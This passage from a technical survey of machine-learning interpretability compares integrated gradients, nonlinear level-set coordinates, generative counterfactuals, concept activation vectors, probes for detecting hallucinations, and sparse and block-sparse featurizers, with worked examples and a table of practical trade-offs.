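The split depends on the path. If x₃ rises first and x₄ second, x₄ gets the whole 4 and x₃ gets nothing. Integrated gradients uses the straight line, which Sundararajan and colleagues prove is the only single path that always gives equal scores to inputs with identical roles and values. Shapley values average over every order in which the inputs could change one at a time. The two methods agree on the worked example but differ on min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is always the smaller along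 the straight line, while the Shapley values are ½ each. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers "somewhat subjective".

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes several other sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients, but notes that each set fixes the type of attribution and the path in advance. The axioms also don't specify which baseline to use. With a black baseline, the difference between input and baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is zero for every black pixel, so a black cat's fur gets zero attribution even if the classifier relies on it.

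Completeness does make omissions visible. In the earlier model with one weight of 1 and a thousand weights of 0.1, suppose every input is 1 and the baseline is 0. The scores add up to 101, and the five largest add up to 1.4, so a list of five leaves out almost 99% of the output. A method that displays only a few inputs could also print the total of the remaining scores, preferably with separate totals for positive and negative scores, because they can cancel.

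A full attribution map can also show context that a short list would leave out. On a photograph of a cabbage butterfly, integrated gradients highlighted parts of the leaf as well as the insect. People can take in 150,000 scores at a glance as a picture but not as a table, so dense attributions suit images better than tabular data such as loan applications.

According to Sundararajan and colleagues, integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations per input. They criticise Shapley values for requiring mixtures of input and baseline that may look nothing like the training data. Integrated gradients has a milder version of this problem, since its straight-line path from baseline to input passes through faded copies of the picture. They turned to axioms because no experiment they considered could separate errors in the attribution method from errors in the model or the effects of unnatural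 inputs. Axioms make clear what a method guarantees, but they can't show whether its scores help anyone.

### Curved coordinates

An active subspace needs two directions to describe x₁² + x₂², the squared distance from the origin, whereas one curved coordinate is enough.

Zhang, Zhang and Hinkle (2019), in *Learning nonlinear level sets for dimensionality reduction in function approximation*, train an invertible neural network that converts the input x into an equally long list of new coordinates z. They want the output to depend on as few of the new coordinates as possible. Let Jᵢ be the direction in which x moves when only zᵢ changes. If Jᵢ is perpendicular to the gradient, x moves along a level set, a set of inputs that all have the same output. The training loss is

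Σ over samples and i of [ωᵢ · (Jᵢ/‖Jᵢ‖) · ∇f]² + λ(det J − 1)²

where J is the matrix with columns Jᵢ. The user sets the weight ωᵢ to zero for coordinates that may affect the output and above zero for the rest. The second term keeps the map from collapsing several inputs into one.

For x₁² + x₂², a solution can be written down by hand. Let z₁ be half the squared distance from the origin and z₂ the angle. Changing the angle moves x around a circle, perpendicular to the gradient, so the first term is zero. This choice of z₁ makes the determinant 1, so the second term is zero too. The solution works on a quarter of the plane, excluding the origin. No continuous invertible map works on the whole plane, because it would have to match closed circles with lines of constant z₁, which don't close.

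Zhang and colleagues tested the method on three functions of two variables, with 121 training points each. One was a bell-shaped bump centred on the edge of a square, so its level sets were open arcs. The network captured the curved level sets, which the linear methods could not. On a function with straight level sets, it approximately recovered the best linear answer, a rotation by 45 degrees. Zhang and colleagues also report better accuracy on two functions of 20 variables, and they used the method to design composite shells for rockets. The method needs the gradient at every training point, which many simulators don't provide. *Level set learning with pseudo-reversible neural networks for nonlinear dimension reduction* (2021) builds on this work with networks that are only approximately invertible.

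Two methods go by the name "deep active subspaces". In *Deep active subspaces*, Bilionis and Tripathy (2019) keep a linear projection and use a deep network only for the link function, which maps the projected numbers to the output. They learn both from outputs alone, without gradients. The linear projection still needs two numbers to represent x₁² + x₂². A 2018 method by the same researchers replaces the projection with a second neural network. In *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance*, Scheidegger (2026) writes it as g(h(x)), where h compresses the input to a few numbers and g predicts the output from them. Since h doesn't have to be invertible, it can compute x₁² + x₂² as a single number over the whole plane.

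With no eigenvalues to show how many numbers h should return, Scheidegger recommends trying one, two, three and so on, and stopping when adding another no longer at least halves the error on held-out data. He illustrates this with a function of 20 inputs that depends on the sum of two squared combinations of them. The linear method finds two large eigenvalues, but the curved version needs only one number.

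The extra flexibility takes data to learn. Scheidegger also tested both methods with 500 examples of the borehole function, a standard benchmark with eight inputs. A cubic polynomial in two linear combinations of the inputs was more accurate than the deep version with two or more numbers. The deep version was more accurate only when each method was limited to one number. He advises fitting the linear method first unless gradients are unavailable, the gap between eigenvalues is unclear or there are many inputs.

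A more basic difficulty for interpretation is that one curved coordinate is nearly always enough. The worked example needs three linear combinations. But let z₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃x₄, z₂ = x₁, z₃ = x₃ and z₄ = x₄. This map is invertible, since x₂ = z₁ − 2z₂ − z₃z₄, and the output depends only on z₁ because z₁ is the output. We learn something about the model when one linear combination is enough, but a flexible encoder that needs only one number may only have reproduced the model's computation.

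The coordinates that don't affect the output can be more informative. In this example, changing z₃ alone raises x₃ by 1 and lowers x₂ by x₄, a trade-off that no single straight direction can describe for every input. Still, curved coordinates are mainly used to predict the output of a slow simulation from few runs, which is what these researchers designed them for.

### Changes that follow the data

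Both sparse and dense changes can produce inputs that never occur in practice. One remedy is to penalise such inputs. Furman and colleagues add the penalty

max(0, δ − p(x′|y′))

where p(x′|y′) estimates how densely the training examples of the target class y′ lie around the changed input x′. They estimate it with a normalizing flow, an invertible network that turns simple random numbers into realistic data and has a density that one can calculate. They set δ at the first quartile of the training data, so about a quarter of the real examples would fall short of it.

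An input with high density isn't necessarily typical. With 1,000 independent standard normal features, the density is highest at the origin, but almost every example lies about 32 units away. A search can therefore satisfy a density threshold by moving towards an average that resembles no real case, such as a blurred face when the inputs are photographs of faces.

A stronger remedy is to search only among inputs that a generative model can produce. Such a model G turns a shorter list of numbers z, the latent code, into an input such as a picture of a face. The search finds a code that reproduces the original picture, then looks for a change δ to the code that minimises

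loss(f(G(z + δ)), target) + λ‖δ‖

and shows the decoded picture G(z + δ). A small step in the code can add a smile, which changes thousands of pixels together, much as a real smile would. Furman and colleagues cite a version from 2020 that learns the codes with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses inputs and reconstructs them. Revise, the algorithm that made the largest edits to handwritten digits in the study by Delaney and colleagues, also searches in this way.

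Newer methods use diffusion models, which generate a picture by removing noise in many small steps. To make a counterfactual, they typically add some noise to the original picture, then remove it while the classifier's gradient pushes each step towards the target class. More noise allows larger changes but preserves less of the original. Each explanation requires running the diffusion model many times, and usually the classifier too.

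The generator has learned to produce pictures like those it was trained on, so a search over its codes can't easily find the scattered, barely visible pixel changes of an adversarial example. This protection is weaker if the search moves to codes far from those of real pictures, which may give strange output.

Requiring counterfactuals to be realistic can hide differences between models. In the earlier example, where two inputs are always equal, a generator trained on the data produces only points of the form (z, z). The models 2x₁, 2x₂ and x₁ + x₂ give the same output at every such point, so they have identical counterfactuals, in which both inputs rise.

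In counterfactual photographs, correlations that the generator learned can look like ones the model uses. The lipstick detector, for example, relied mainly on the eyes. If a generator had learned that lipstick and eye make-up go together, its counterfactual would probably add both, and a viewer would naturally attribute the change in the detector's output to the lipstick. A generator can also hide features that the model does use. One that smoothed away watermarks would never have revealed that a classifier associated them with Granny Smith apples.

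An analyst can separate the two influences by copying parts of the generated picture, such as only the lips or only the eyes, into the original and running the classifier on each composite. The composites are less realistic than the generated picture, but they show which part of the change affected the classifier's output.

### Concepts as directions inside the model

Each layer of a network passes a list of numbers, its activations, to the next layer. A direction in the space of these activations can correspond to something, such as stripes, that no fixed set of pixels represents.

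Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, find such directions from examples:

1. Collect pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. In some of their experiments, 30 pictures of the concept were enough.
2. Record one layer's activations for both sets and train a linear classifier to tell them apart.
3. Take the vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept. This is the concept activation vector.
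4. For each picture of a class such as zebras, calculate the directional derivative of the zebra score along this vector.
5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the derivative is positive.

Any collection of pictures, even a random one, gives a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the process, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and accept a concept only if its average score differs significantly from 0.5.

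This score depends only on the sign of the derivative, so it can miss a strong effect or give a weak one a high score. If the derivative is 3 for half the zebras and −3 for the rest, as with x₄ in the earlier group with opposed halves, the score is 0.5 and the test rejects the concept. A concept with a derivative of 0.01 for every zebra would score 1. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the size of the derivatives instead. A histogram of the derivatives would show both problems.

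The method can test only concepts that somebody has thought of and collected pictures for. Those pictures can also add unintended associations to the concept's vector. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of neckties by similarity to a "model women" vector, the top ones all showed women wearing neckties. When they ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" vector, pinstripes came first. Such rankings are useful for checking what a vector captures besides the intended concept.

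The AGOP can also find directions in activations. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) collect prompts labelled for a concept, such as whether a text contains a hallucination (a false statement presented as fact). As few as 64 prompts can be enough. They train a recursive feature machine at every layer of a language model to predict the label from the activations, and use the top eigenvectors of its AGOP as concept vectors. A final predictor combines the activations' projections onto these vectors across all layers.

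The table gives the accuracy of detecting hallucinations, or prompts likely to cause them, from the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The middle column shows the best result that used a recursive feature machine at some stage, and the last column the best that used only linear or logistic regression.

| Benchmark | With a recursive feature machine | Linear or logistic regression only |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions and answers | 93.8% | 93.5% |
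| HaluEval, general | 84.6% | 84.0% |
| FAVA | 68.4% | 66.1% |
| HaluEval-Wild | 70.2% | 68.6% |

The recursive feature machine scores slightly higher than linear probes on every benchmark. On the last two, the difference is smaller than the reported uncertainty of about four to six points. Simple linear probes evidently capture most of the same information. On the first benchmark, both methods did far better than GPT-4o, now an old model, which scored 65.2% when asked to judge the texts directly.

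This AGOP uses the gradients of the small predictor, not those of the language model. Its top eigenvector is the direction in the activations that best reveals the label, and the language model might not use that direction. As separate evidence that it matters, Beaglehole and colleagues steered the model towards Shakespearean English, other languages and dishonest answers by adding a multiple of a concept vector to the activations at every layer. To find which directions the later layers respond to in ordinary use, one would compute the gradient of the language model's output with respect to the activations and average its outer product.

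### Few active features, not few changed inputs

Concept vectors need labelled examples. A sparse autoencoder looks for directions without them. It rewrites a layer's activations a as a weighted sum of directions from a long list, its dictionary. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, write the training objective as

minimise ‖a − zD‖² + λR(z), with z = ReLU(aW)

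Each row of D is one direction, or feature, and z measures how strongly each feature is active. The penalty R(z) keeps most entries of z at zero. Some versions instead allow at most k active features for each input.

Sparsity here means that few features are active, not that few inputs change. In a test with artificial data, Bhalla and colleagues used a dictionary of 512 features for activations of 128 numbers and allowed four features to be active at a time. One feature can still involve all 128 numbers. A feature's strength can also depend on every word of a text, since the earlier layers combine the words. A feature labelled "debt" may be easy to understand, but it doesn't show which words or figures to change.

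Single directions also fit some concepts poorly. Bhalla and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 on sentences that differed mainly in one attribute, such as the day of the week, the temperature or a colour. When they plotted the activations with PCA, the days formed a loop and the colours formed a curved surface. They call these curved, low-dimensional shapes "manifolds".

The days of the week show why a sparse autoencoder might break up such a shape. If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle, a dictionary with one feature pointing at each day can reproduce any day exactly with a single active feature. Two shared axes would also describe the circle, but most days would then need two active features. The sparsity penalty therefore favours seven separate features, and the dictionary does not encode that Thursday follows Wednesday or that Monday follows Sunday. For a continuous quantity such as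 temperature, the points where one feature takes over from the next are also arbitrary. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this as a reason why sparse autoencoders often find different features when retrained.

They prove that, under certain conditions, an idealised sparse decoder can describe a whole shape with one small, fixed set of features. For a circle, two features must span the circle's plane, the reconstruction error must be low, and no two features in the dictionary may have a cosine similarity above 1/3. The features for neighbouring days in the example have a cosine similarity of 0.62, so a dictionary containing them fails the last condition.

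On artificial data with known shapes, Bhalla and colleagues found that recovery was best with about four active features. With fewer, the dictionary split shapes among unrelated groups of features, and with more, many redundant features were active at every point. In real models they found a mixture of shared and local features, which they call dilution. The features together still reconstruct the activations, so the information isn't lost. They could recover the artificial shapes by grouping features that tend to be active together, but they consider this unreliable when features respond to a mixture of things.

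They also moved the activations gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, and the model's predictions changed smoothly. This shows that these positions affect the output, but the predictions would probably also change smoothly if each day had its own direction. Moving from Monday to Wednesday would test the loop better. If the model uses the curve, Tuesday should become much more likely along the curve than along the straight line.

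### Blocks of directions

*Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, by Fel, Kowal and Byun, describes featurizers that group the directions into blocks and limit the number of active blocks. Every direction within an active block can vary freely. In the simplest version, the encoder calculates the length of each block's part of z and keeps the few blocks with the longest parts. One block with two directions could then represent all seven days of the week.

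On artificial data, the blocks recovered the true shapes much better than a sparse autoencoder, even when the comparison used the autoencoder's best directions for each shape. The researchers then trained block-sparse featurizers on two existing image models. In DINOv3, which analyses images, one block represented arches, and different positions within it matched the bottom and top of an arch. In Stable Diffusion XL, which generates images, moving through one block produced pretzels of different shapes.

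Another test used InceptionV1, an older image classifier with neurons that respond to curves at particular angles. One block covered the full range of angles continuously, while the neurons and the features of a sparse autoencoder each covered only part of it. The block also contained components that repeat every 180 degrees, which explains why some of the neurons respond equally to a curve and to the same curve turned upside down.

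Fel and colleagues conclude that most visual concepts have two to four dimensions. They gave each block 16 directions and measured its stable rank, the effective number of directions it uses. Across 32,000 concepts in DINOv3, the stable rank rarely exceeded four. But the method penalizes each active block rather than each direction within it, so combining several related one-dimensional features in a block adds no penalty. This probably inflates the measured number of dimensions. Because the blocks could have used all 16 directions and didn't, the finding that concepts need only a few dimensions is firmer than the finding that they need more than one. Several researchers worked on both this method and the study of sparse autoencoders, so tests by other groups would help.

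### Features of the data or of the model

Activations are calculated from the inputs, so patterns in the data carry over into them whether or not later layers use those patterns. Suppose the values of two measurements always lie on a curve when plotted against each other, and a layer passes both unchanged to later layers, which process them separately. A sparse autoencoder could divide the curve into dozens of features, none of which would correspond to anything the model calculates.

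Unused directions can also come from the model's own calculations. Ten neurons may together approximate a single number, which the next layer reads as one weighted sum of their activations. The activations also vary along the other nine directions, but this variation has no effect on the output.

The sparsity penalty can also hide structure. Suppose a model represents the language of a text, French or German, separately from its topic, sport or politics. A dictionary with one feature each for French, German, sport and politics needs two active features per text, while a dictionary with "French sport", "French politics", "German sport" and "German politics" needs only one. The penalty therefore pushes training towards the second dictionary, even if later layers always read language and topic separately.

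The usual way to check that a feature isn't merely a pattern in the data is to remove or add it and see whether the output changes as its label predicts. This test is good at ruling out features with no effect, but it doesn't identify the direction the model uses. If the output depends only on one direction, with a slope of 1, then a direction with a cosine of 0.9 to it has a slope of 0.9, so both would pass.

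A second reply is to include the later layers in the search, for example by training the dictionary to preserve the model's final output or by using gradients as well as activations. This removes directions that have no effect, but it may not settle the choice between "French sport" and "French" plus "sport". That choice hardly matters for finding out whether a model registers that a text is in French, since either dictionary will do, but predicting what the model will do with a new combination, such as Italian sport, requires knowing how it combines the parts.

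### Access, cost, realism and checking

The table compares the alternatives on practical grounds. "Access" means what an analyst must be able to obtain from the model.

| Method | Access | Main cost | Realism of what it tests | Checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Gradients | 20–300 gradients per input | Blends of the input and a baseline, often unrealistic | Scores must add up to the change in output, but this doesn't confirm any single score |
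| Level-set learning | Outputs and gradients | Training an invertible network | As realistic as the sampled inputs | Predict outputs for new inputs |
| Nonlinear encoder | Outputs | A few hundred runs or more, plus training | As realistic as the sampled inputs | Predict outputs for new inputs |
| Generative counterfactuals | Outputs, usually gradients | Training or obtaining a generator, then a search per input | High, if the generator is good | Easy to confirm that the decision changes, harder to say which part of the change did it |
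| Concept activation vectors | Activations and gradients | Example pictures and many small classifiers | Real inputs, with tiny steps in the activations | Compare with vectors from random pictures |
| AGOP of a probe on activations | Activations | As few as 64 labelled prompts per concept | Real inputs for detection, artificial activations for steering | Predict held-out labels, then steer |
| Sparse autoencoders and block-sparse featurizers | Activations | Training on a large set of activations | Real inputs for finding features, artificial activations for steering | Reconstruction error is easy to measure, but the meaning of a feature is not |

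An outside auditor who can only submit inputs and read outputs is limited to the nonlinear encoder and generative counterfactuals found without gradients. The methods that use activations need an open model or the developer's cooperation.

Tests inside the model can also be unrealistic. Adding a large multiple of a concept vector can produce activations that no real input would cause, and the later layers may respond to them as erratically as a classifier does to a half-masked photograph. A bank that finds a "debt" feature in its model should therefore also change the debts in real applications, by amounts that occur among its customers, and see whether the decisions change.
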